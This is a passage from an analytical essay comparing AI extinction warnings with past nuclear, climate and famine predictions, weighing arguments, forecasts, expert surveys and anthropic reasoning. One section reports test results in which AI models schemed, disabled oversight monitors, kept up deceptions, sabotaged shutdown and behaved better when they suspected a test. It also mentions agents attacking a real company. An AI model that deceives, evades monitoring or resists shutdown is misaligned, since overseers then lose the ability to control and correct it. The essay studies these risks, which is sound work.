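| Near deadline | The 1970s | "Soon" | None, only a triggering event |
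| Two futures | Only after the first famines, which he thought certain | Extinction or disarmament | Implied: build it or don't |
| Worldwide authority | American pressure abroad | Not in this passage | Implied, since one builder anywhere is enough |
| Conversion | Hardly: incentives, then compulsion | An awakening | None |

Like Schell's passage, the AI passage presents two possible futures, one of which is the death of everyone. Ehrlich's prologue did not predict that everyone would die. The two books that did also propose similar remedies. Schell thought nations would have to give up their sovereignty, and Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that bans developing superintelligence and puts powerful computer chips under supervision.

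Yudkowsky and Soares differ most from apocalyptic prophets in giving no date, though other AI warners do give dates, as Coxon did with "the end of the decade". They also do not blame human wickedness. They argue that a company with the best intentions would kill everyone just as surely as a greedy one, because nobody knows how to give a superintelligent machine the right goals. Unlike a prophet who expects God's judgement, they limit their claim to current techniques and understanding, so new knowledge could in principle remove the danger.

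In another respect, Yudkowsky's wider views are closer to the Book of Revelation than Ehrlich's or Schell's. As Ben Landau-Taylor notes in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Yudkowsky has held that a superintelligence with the right goals would create a permanent utopia. Ehrlich and Schell hoped for little more than the world's survival. Yudkowsky's two outcomes, paradise and death, both follow from the assumption that a machine could become far more capable than all of humanity. A critic who finds the pair suspiciously dramatic needs to challenge that assumption directly.

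Unlike most prophets, Ehrlich also considered that he might be wrong. The Nation points out that he called his last chapter "What If I'm Wrong?" He answered that people would still be better fed, better housed and happier. That may not have been true of the men whom India later sterilised by force.

### When people began to fear extinction

In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) uses the term "existential mood" for what a society takes for granted about whether human extinction is possible, how likely it is, how soon it could come and what could cause it. Torres argues that for most of Western history, nearly everybody thought humanity was indestructible. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes believed that people would disappear from the earth but return in the next cycle. Christians expected humanity to survive the end of the world. This began to change in the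 nineteenth century as Christian belief weakened, and writers such as Byron and Mary Shelley imagined a world without people.

In the early 1850s, physicists worked out the second law of thermodynamics. It implied that the sun would eventually burn out and the Earth would freeze, so human extinction came to seem certain but very distant. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1903, decades before he gave odds on nuclear war, that all human achievement was "destined to extinction in the vast death of the solar system". In Torres's longer history, nuclear weapons then made extinction seem possible within a lifetime, and since about 2000 people have also feared technologies that nobody has yet built.

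*The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Harper, 2024) concentrates on the 1920s. In his 1924 essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", Winston Churchill wondered whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day have the force of a thousand tons of cordite. The Hiroshima bomb, 21 years later, had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, though it weighed more than four tons. Churchill was right that bombs would become far more powerful, but the next war did not end the human race. Fear of thinking machines dates from the same decade. Robots exterminate humanity in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which so disturbed the Japanese biologist Makoto Nishimura that he set out to build kinder robots.

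Harper says that after rapid change, such fears grow into short, intense "extinction panics", often started by powerful people. He thinks the panic lies in believing that humanity is too selfish and violent to save itself. He attributes some panics to faulty or misused science, including the fear of famine in the 1960s and 1970s, and others to real threats, including those of the Cold War. He wants governments to take the risks of AI seriously. The panics don't follow the hundred-year schedule in his title, since he also mentions one in early nineteenth-century England and several after 1945.

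Landau-Taylor dates popular fear of technological doom to the end of the First World War. He finds none in the 1770s, when industry was young, or in the 1860s, when trains and factories were changing city life. Some British intellectuals in the 1860s worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. After 1918, he writes, nearly every thinker worried that the next war would destroy civilisation. His evidence is a book about metals, a science fiction novel and speeches by politicians, including a 1932 speech by Clement Attlee, whom he wrongly calls prime minister (Attlee took office in 1945). These sources record what educated people said, so they are weak evidence of what the public feared.

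He then describes a pattern that begins with intellectuals working out what would happen in an extreme case, usually with sound reasoning. Some of them vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, using looser assumptions but adding careful caveats. Journalists, activists and novelists spread the description without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument. The pattern closely fits the Arctic ice case and the claim that humanity had five years, but it fits global warming itself poorly, because the temperature kept rising whether or not people were interested.

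The three histories give different starting dates because they cover different groups. In all three, the fear of extinction varies over time. It grew after physicists discovered the second law of thermodynamics, after machine guns and shells had killed millions, and after Hiroshima. We could learn nothing about the danger from a fear that never changed, but people had reasons for becoming more afraid, even if they often feared the wrong thing or feared it too soon. Landau-Taylor himself accepts that technology's power to destroy has kept growing.

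### Does the form count against a warning?

If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in twelve years, they would name a date, describe one future in which people deflected it and another in which they didn't, and ask the world's governments to act together. Their warning would be true and would still have three of the four features, because those features come from the situation. Flannery argues similarly in *Why We Must Stop Saying "Climate Apocalypse"* that people use the apocalyptic story about global warming because few other stories convey how large a change most scientists expect.

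True warnings can take an apocalyptic form. While Rowland was working out what CFCs would do to the ozone layer, he told his wife that the work was going well but looked like the end of the world. The remedy was a treaty that every country has now joined. John Houghton, who chaired the IPCC's scientific working group when it made its 1990 projection, called global warming a "weapon of mass destruction" in a 2003 newspaper article that Hulme quotes. The projection still passed when tested against measured temperatures.

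Hulme also quotes the scientist James Lovelock, who wrote in 2006 that billions would die and that "the few breeding pairs of people that survive" would be in the Arctic by 2100. No IPCC assessment supports that, and Lovelock later admitted he had been alarmist. Houghton and Lovelock used the same kind of language about the same danger, so a reader could not have told from it whose claims the science supported.

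The fourth feature, conversion, is more informative. Stopping an asteroid wouldn't require anyone to become a better person. When someone warns of a danger and proposes as the remedy a way of life he already wanted for other reasons, a listener may fairly wonder whether that preference led him to believe in the danger.

Landau-Taylor makes a better argument than simply pointing to the likeness. He thinks there is a huge audience for stories about the end of the world, so a warning can become famous even if its argument has large gaps. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings and ten are true. If fame depended mainly on evidence, eight of the true warnings and nine of the 90 false ones might become famous, and a famous warning would have a 47% chance of being true. If gripping stories raised the number of famous false warnings to 45, the chance would fall to 15%.

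Popularity would then be poor evidence, and people should trust famous warnings less than they would if only good arguments spread. But 15% is still higher than the 10% for warnings in general. Fame counts against a warning only if false warnings spread more easily than true ones. That may happen, because a careful forecaster has to include doubts that make a story less compelling. Rode and Fischbeck found that climate forecasts with stated uncertainty had a smaller presence online, which is some evidence for this.

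It is less clear that extinction by AI is such an appealing story. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, Americans found warnings of extinction less compelling than warnings about jobs and children. Landau-Taylor also lists fears that never caught on, such as self-copying nanomachines and particle accelerator accidents, so predicting the end of the world is not enough to make a story popular.

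The lower trust applies to what a person can infer from a warning's fame, so it no longer matters once she has examined the evidence herself. It applies equally to popular promises that AI will cure every disease, which are appealing stories like the one heard by people who went to radioactive spas.

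## What evidence do AI warnings rest on, compared with the others?

The evidence that AI could cause human extinction consists of an argument about how very capable machines would behave, tests of existing systems, the pace of recent progress, and expert opinion. The case depends mostly on the argument, because nobody has yet built the kind of machine it describes.

### The argument and its weakest premise

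Hendrycks and colleagues and many others have made the argument in similar forms. It has five premises:

1. Companies will build AI systems far more capable than people at nearly everything, including research, planning and persuasion.
2. Developers don't know how to make sure that such a system has the goals they intend, so at least one will have different goals.
3. A system with almost any lasting goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing it, because either would make the goal harder to reach.
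4. The system would succeed, and people would get no second chance.
5. Everyone would then die.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out premise 3 in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even without malice or fear, the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. The premise could fail for a system without lasting goals, or for one trained to accept correction, but nobody knows how to guarantee either in a machine more capable than its makers.

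Premise 4 is the weakest. If people could shut down the first few machines that resisted them, developers would learn from those failures, as engineers learned from boiler explosions and air crashes. Experts who disagree about extinction also tend to disagree about this premise. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions that guests reached on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. They compared Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and thinks the danger is overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people cannot control superintelligence. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

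LeCun argues that people have found countermeasures to every past breakthrough, and that new methods spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of AI to a perpetual motion machine, because it would need the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more. Both arguments are weaker than they sound. LeCun's examples all come from dangers that people survived. Yampolskiy's argument shows at most that nobody can guarantee safety, which is also true of bridges, and it doesn't show that disaster is likely.

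Much of the fear of having no second chance comes from the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. Whether this would happen depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In a simple model, AI does all the research, and each doubling of its ability doubles the amount of research done in a month. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes three-quarters as long. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next would take 9, the one after that 6.75, and so on. The endless series would fit into four years, so only a physical limit could stop it. If each doubling instead requires three times as much research as the last, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows.

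Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of such a process may already be visible, since AI agents now do much of the engineering behind new models. They also cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who has made one of the strongest cases against it. He argues that ideas usually get harder to find, and notes that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The sum above also leaves out the chips and electricity that more research would need. Estimates for AI research are too rough to show whether each doubling takes more or less than twice the work of the last, so premise 4 remains possible but unproven.

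### What tests of existing systems show

Researchers can already test parts of premises 2 and 3. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), the evaluation group Apollo Research gave six models a goal and access to information showing that their developers wanted something else. Five of the six schemed in at least one test, for example by trying to disable the software that monitored them. After scheming, OpenAI's o1 model kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers to follow-up questions.

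In 2025 another group, Palisade Research, gave models a list of maths problems and, while they were working, warned them that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still did so in 7. Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, then found that the resistance disappeared if the instructions said plainly that the shutdown mattered more than the maths. They concluded that the model had been unsure which order to follow and had no wish to survive. It is reassuring that one clear sentence was enough to stop the resistance, but premise 3 doesn't require a wish to survive. A system that puts finishing its task first has a reason to prevent a shutdown, and that seems to be what happened.

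Tests have become harder to interpret because models sometimes recognise them. When OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 in 2025 to stop acting covertly, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also remarked more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness made it behave better. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear when the model does not think it is being tested. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is more worrying in this respect because its target was a real company.

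*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, explains how little such figures settle. If a model keeps up a deception 85% of the time, we still don't know when it would begin one or how people would react. Lohn also cites a study in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The simulations had two rival powers, as the world did around 1960, and nobody knows how far real leaders would follow a machine's advice.

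These results are good evidence that developers do not fully control what their systems do. They are no evidence about whether people would lose a serious contest with a more capable system, or whether anyone would survive one. If the risk is split into the chance that AI escapes control and the chance that everyone then dies, the results are a reason to raise only the first estimate. Counting the harm AI has done so far wouldn't settle the second either. titotal observes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that such a count would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but would describe today's technology rather than the future systems that worry people.

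### Most forecasts of progress were too slow

Sceptics used to have a good reply to premise 1, which was that people have predicted thinking machines since the 1950s and been wrong. Recent forecasts have mostly been wrong in the other direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened, including forecasts of his own:

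| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
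| Solution of a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI announced one in September 2026 |

The problem in the last row, one of the Millennium Prize problems, concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. In December 2024, less than two years before OpenAI announced its solution, the researchers gave their date of 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict it in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

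Superforecasters, who have the best records in forecasting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd reckons that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. He also cites an estimate that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*, which Recht had ridiculed as an extrapolation. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output.

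Todd's comparison is limited because he chose which forecasts to score. The five misses also share one cause, since AI began improving faster in 2024 and few people expected that to last, so they are closer to one independent miss than to five. High test scores also don't show that a system can run a company or a laboratory. Still, the record removes the easiest reason for dismissing premise 1, and it means that safety researchers may have less time than they thought. It has no direct bearing on the other four premises, because a forecaster could predict every benchmark score correctly without knowing whether a superhuman system would obey people.

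### What the experts say

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One question asked for the probability, with no deadline, that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Kestin and Soares, who adapted the question for their Harvard audience, 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

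The table compares these answers with those from a forecasting tournament in late 2022 and from a recent survey of AI models:

| Who answered | Event | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | Mean 16.2% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Middle half: 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Middle half: near 0% to 1% |
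| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 10% | Middle 90%: 3.5% to 15.8% |

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey. Grace and colleagues found that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. If none of the researchers who didn't respond would have given that answer, the share among everyone invited would be only 6 to 8%. That assumption is extreme, but worried researchers may well have been more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who had led the survey four times by 2025, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate its methods. Her team paid participants and told them little about the questions beforehand, which should have reduced this bias.

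The answers also varied with the wording in a way that suggests guesswork. When the team asked a different group about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%, twice the figure for AI advances in general. Losing control is only one way AI could cause either outcome, so the risk from it can't be higher than the overall risk from AI.

Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from under 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for Yampolskiy. Some of this spread arises because people answer different questions. The list gives 46% for Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, but that was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in that time at 20%. In September 2026, Chivers quoted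 him in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

The AI models agree with one another far more than the human experts do, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The models all learned from much the same writing about AI, so their 241 similar answers provide little more evidence than one would. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), but researchers do not yet know how far that skill extends to unusual ones.

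Researchers agree more about what to do. The 2023 respondents broadly wanted research on reducing AI risks to have higher priority. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. But a person can hold that view because they are worried about misinformation or lost jobs, so it doesn't show that most researchers expect extinction.

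### Can anyone justify a probability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they examine how a forecaster might justify one. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past AI takeovers to count. An astronomer can use the frequency of small impacts and the laws of physics to work out how often huge asteroids strike, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgement, which people usually trust if the forecaster has a good record.

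Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record doesn't show that their estimates of very rare events are reliable. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second might put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, which is 10,000 times too high, yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she was worse under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. They also give reasons why estimates may be too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and one popular scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a zero chance to something that then happens.

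The size of these errors matters because the stakes are so large. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. Nobody has the evidence to tell which estimate is more accurate, but a government that compared expected deaths with the cost of a policy could reach opposite conclusions depending on which one it used.

Their critique of the numbers is convincing, but they go too far when they say that, if anyone's estimates deserve weight, it should be the forecasting experts' rather than the AI experts'. They accept that people can show skill at predicting AI milestones, and the superforecasters have since done worse than the AI experts at predicting them. This removes a reason for preferring the superforecasters' lower figure for extinction, though it doesn't show that the figure is wrong.

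The critique also does not support one policy over another as clearly as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. They write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader commented on the essay that if the risk is so uncertain, nobody can be confident about the effect of restrictions either. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that people who want to limit others' freedom must justify it. That is a fair demand of someone who proposes a general pause, but a weaker objection to outside testing. They themselves favour measures that would be useful even if the risk were negligible.

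Lohn suggests replacing the single probability with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). An expert who says 25% might mean *C* = 0.25, *N* = 0.75 and *I* = 0, or might mean *C* = 0.001, *N* = 0.003 and *I* = 0.996, since *C*/(*C* + *N*) is 25% in both cases. An expert with the first set of numbers knows a great deal and thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely, while one with the second set knows almost nothing. Lohn thinks ignorance is the larger part of the uncertainty about AI, which would explain why one study found a "concerned" group at 25% and a sceptical group at 0.1%.

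### Could AI kill everyone?

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, examined premise 5 without estimating any probability. Their lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it by looking for ways AI could cause extinction through nuclear weapons, disease or climate change.

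The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could fire all 12,000-plus in existence. They considered disease a more serious threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would also have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether this was likely or rule it out.

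RAND's researchers think carbon dioxide would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but far more powerful greenhouse gases might if someone secretly made enough of them. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, their report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear what part AI would play.

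In all three scenarios, the AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control key physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build such a system, perhaps by accident. He opposes shutting down AI development because people would lose its benefits. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the worst greenhouse gases, better monitoring of diseases, and research on AI safety.

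The study shows that killing everyone would be very hard, which people who talk casually about extinction tend to forget. But its first requirement is questionable. People have driven many species to extinction without trying to, mostly by taking their land, and machines that ran their own mines, factories and power stations might do the same to people. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, makes a different objection. RAND imagined an AI attacking a world that people still ran, but an AI that had already taken control could pursue the survivors for as long as it liked. If premise 4 is true, RAND's obstacles offer much less protection.

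### The four cases side by side

The table compares one central claim from each case, and these claims are not equally severe. The climate evidence would look much weaker if the claim were about extinction, because the IPCC does not project that outcome.

| | Nuclear: a war could kill most people | Climate: emissions would warm the Earth | Population: mass famine in the 1970s | AI: it could kill everyone |
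|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | Yes for blast, disputed for soot | Yes | Yes, but it left out better crops | Partly |
| Observed precedent | Two bombed cities, no nuclear winter | Warm and cold periods in the past | Famines, but none so large | None |
| Quantitative model | Several, which disagree | Many, which broadly agree | Simple sums about food and births | None for extinction |
| Retrospective test | None without a war | Mostly passed | Failed | Only for capability |
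| Expert agreement | On direct deaths, not on famine | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Early signs | Near-misses | Measured warming | Bad harvests in 1965 and 1966 | Deception in tests, unauthorised attacks |

Researchers have observed unintended behaviour in AI systems, but they have only arguments for the steps from there to extinction. Nuclear winter also depends on an uncertain step, which is how high soot would rise. However, physicists can measure the fuel in a city and simulate a fire, whereas nobody can simulate a contest with a machine more capable than the person writing the simulation.

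AI has no precedent because people have never shared the Earth with anything more capable than themselves. The nearest comparison is the extinctions people have caused, which show that a large gap in ability can be fatal to the weaker side without any malice. But this comparison may exaggerate the danger, because people design AI and can test it first, which no other species could do with humans.

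Researchers have quantitative models of how fast AI improves, but no model takes a description of an AI system and calculates the chance that everyone dies. Someone could assign a probability to each of the five premises and multiply them, but the result would contain no information beyond the guesses. Even if a climate model is wrong about future emissions, researchers can separately check whether it correctly predicts the warming those emissions cause. AI forecasts have no comparable part to check, so past forecasts can be tested only on what they predicted about capability.

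Most experts take the risk from AI seriously, but they disagree widely about how large it is. Estimates of 0.1% and 25% both justify some concern, but they justify very different policies. By comparison, the Charney panel's highest estimate of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide was only three times its lowest.

Failures in tests are the early signs people should expect if premises 2 and 3 are true. The same failures might also appear if those premises were false and developers were still learning to build reliable products. Ehrlich also relied on early signs, and he mistook two poor harvests for the start of a collapse.

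### Three predictions from before 2020

Writers who warn about AI have predicted when certain advances would happen, and a few of those predictions can now be checked. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that programs for playing the board game Go might beat the human world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate. A program from Google DeepMind beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016, and the top-ranked player in 2017. This happened about seven years earlier than Bostrom predicted because a new training method made Go programs improve much faster.

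A much worse prediction came from the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2001 it guessed that its own AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute never built such a system, and nobody else had by 2020. Yudkowsky's views have changed a lot since then. He now avoids giving dates, which is sensible after such a miss but makes his predictions harder to check.

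It is too early to judge the third prediction, which comes from a 2012–2013 poll of experts reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). The median respondent gave a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. No such machines existed by the end of 2022, which is consistent with the 10% forecast. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 of AI that outperforms people at nearly all tasks, which is a harder standard. Todd's comparison suggests that such AI may arrive before then.

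Of the two predictions whose dates have passed, one expected AI to progress too slowly and the other far too fast, so they show no consistent bias. Neither the predictions nor the poll gave a date for a catastrophe. The predictions therefore test how well these people judged the pace of AI, but not their claims about its dangers.

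## Do past failed predictions count against AI warnings?

Few AI extinction warnings have reached the dates they predicted, so people who doubt them often point to earlier warnings. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, James Lewis calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" and says the others all proved wrong. He cites the *New Republic*, which announced an age of famine in 1964, and writers in the early 1970s who thought the Earth could not sustain four billion people. Mueller adds examples from the 1940s. H. G. Wells wrote that the end of "everything we call life" was close, and the American diplomat Joseph Grew thought a war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world". Mueller writes that when the Cold War ended, the alarmists moved on to Japan, then China, then terrorism, and now AI.

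These people were clever, and their reasons often sounded good at the time. If such people keep predicting disasters that don't come, then a good-sounding warning from another clever person is weak evidence that a disaster is coming. Lewis also suggests that these predictions persist because frightening stories draw bigger audiences than happy ones. Pessimists Archive says evolution has left people prone to see doom where there is none. It quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asks how many years must pass without the world ending before a believer accepts that his reason for expecting the end was wrong.

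A person can argue from failed predictions without knowing anything about AI. This makes the argument attractive, but its strength depends entirely on what the record of past predictions contains and how much anyone can infer from it.

### What ten failures imply

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that can be used to estimate the chance that a warning will come true. If *s* of *n* past warnings came true, the estimated chance for the next is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If ten past warnings of doom had all failed, the rule would still give the next one a 1/12 chance, or about 8%. That is higher than the 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment that the median AI researcher gave in 2023.

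The 8% is not a sensible estimate of the risk from AI, though, because the rule assumes that every warning has the same unknown chance of being true and that the outcomes are independent. It also assumes that, before seeing any cases, a person considers every chance from 0 to 100% equally likely. The rule therefore gives 50% before any warning has failed, which hardly anyone would believe about predictions of doom. Someone else might start at 1%, as confidently as if she had already seen one warning in a hundred come true. Ten more failures would lower her estimate to 1/110, or 0.9%, so both answers come mostly from the starting assumption.

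The ten warnings are also probably not independent. Grew, Morgenthau and Schell all feared another great war, so their three failed predictions should count as closer to one. If the ten warnings concerned only three separate dangers, Laplace's rule would give 1/5, or 20%. Lowering the estimate to 0.1% would take about a thousand independent failures.

Counting years of survival instead of warnings provides far more data, but only about long-standing dangers. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction is *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is about e^(−*μt*). At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is roughly one in a million, so the real risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes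 is almost certainly lower. Using the two million years that the genus *Homo* has existed, they estimated that the yearly risk is below 1 in 870,000.

They add that there is no such guarantee for dangers our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear war. AI is another such danger. Humanity has never lived alongside machines far more capable than itself at nearly everything, so its long survival is no evidence about whether it would survive doing so.

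### Disasters that leave nobody to count them

People can only look back on a history in which humanity survived, however high the risk of extinction was. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005), prompted partly by fears that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, made this point about cosmic disasters. Even if such disasters were very frequent, people would still find themselves on a planet that had escaped so far.

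Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how large the resulting error might be. Suppose 200 planets like the Earth each have an even chance of a huge volcanic eruption that leaves survivors only one time in ten. About 100 planets have the eruption and people survive on ten of them, which leaves 110 planets with people. Only one in 11 of those planets has an eruption in its past, although the true chance was one in two, or 5.5 times as high. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

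Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence. He imagines Jill, a Martian in no danger, who studies the Earth and learns that many generations have passed without a fatal eruption. She should conclude that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on the Earth, knows the same facts, so he should conclude the same, even though he would not exist if a fatal eruption had happened.

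Thomas argues that the 5.5-fold correction leaves out how unlikely long survival is on a dangerous planet. In the example, people there have a 55% chance of surviving each period, so their chance of surviving 20 in a row is about 1 in 156,000. If eruptions came in only one period in 11, that chance would be 18%. People who have survived 20 periods and found few eruptions in their past therefore probably live on a planet where eruptions really are rare.

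Thomas's reply is convincing for risks with a long record, such as volcanoes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took the worry about selection more seriously than he does, but they also found that selection made little difference in most of their models. A species that survived a high risk by luck would usually have had to develop science quickly, so it would look back on a much shorter history than our 200,000 years.

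Ten warnings are a very short record, however. If each had carried a 50% chance of human extinction, humanity would have had about one chance in 1,000 of surviving them all, so survival is good evidence against risks that large. If each had carried a 1% chance, humanity would have had a 90% chance of surviving all ten, and if each had carried a 0.1% chance, 99%. Even if Thomas is entirely right, survival is therefore very weak evidence about whether the risk from each was 1% or 0.1%.

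One way around the problem is to count smaller disasters, which leave survivors to record them. Ćirković and colleagues suggest this for asteroids, since small craters are common enough to show how quickly impacts become rarer with size, and craters elsewhere in the solar system provide a check. For warnings of doom, the smaller disasters are wars, famines and epidemics, some of which followed warnings. In 1898 the Polish banker Jan Bloch predicted that a war between the great powers would become a long deadlock between entrenched armies and bring hunger and social collapse. The First World War killed about ten million soldiers, many of them in trenches, and brought down four empires.

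Warnings of mass death have come true more often than warnings of extinction. But extrapolating from small disasters to large ones is risky unless the same process causes both. Large and small asteroids obey the same physics, whereas an AI system that fails while people can still correct it may be a poor guide to one they can no longer correct.

### Which cases to count

Citing one failed warning adds no information, since everybody already knows that some warnings fail. A 2024 social media thread compared fear of AI with old fears of coffee, arguing that coffee turned out to be safe, so AI presumably would be too. The usual reply is that people can just as easily name warnings that came true. The coffee example would be slightly informative if the writer had picked it at random from all past warnings, but he chose it because it failed. It may also be a poor example, because kings feared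 that coffee houses would breed revolution, and French revolutionaries did meet in them.

People who worry about AI sometimes argue in the same way, pointing out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933 and that Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. Rutherford's mistake shows that a great scientist can wrongly call something impossible, but not how often that happens. Scientists have correctly called other things impossible, such as perpetual motion machines.

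False reassurances can still have terrible consequences. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price recalls that NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000 for each space shuttle flight, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. The night before the *Challenger* launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that built its booster rockets argued for hours that the cold might make the seals fail. Managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' figure.

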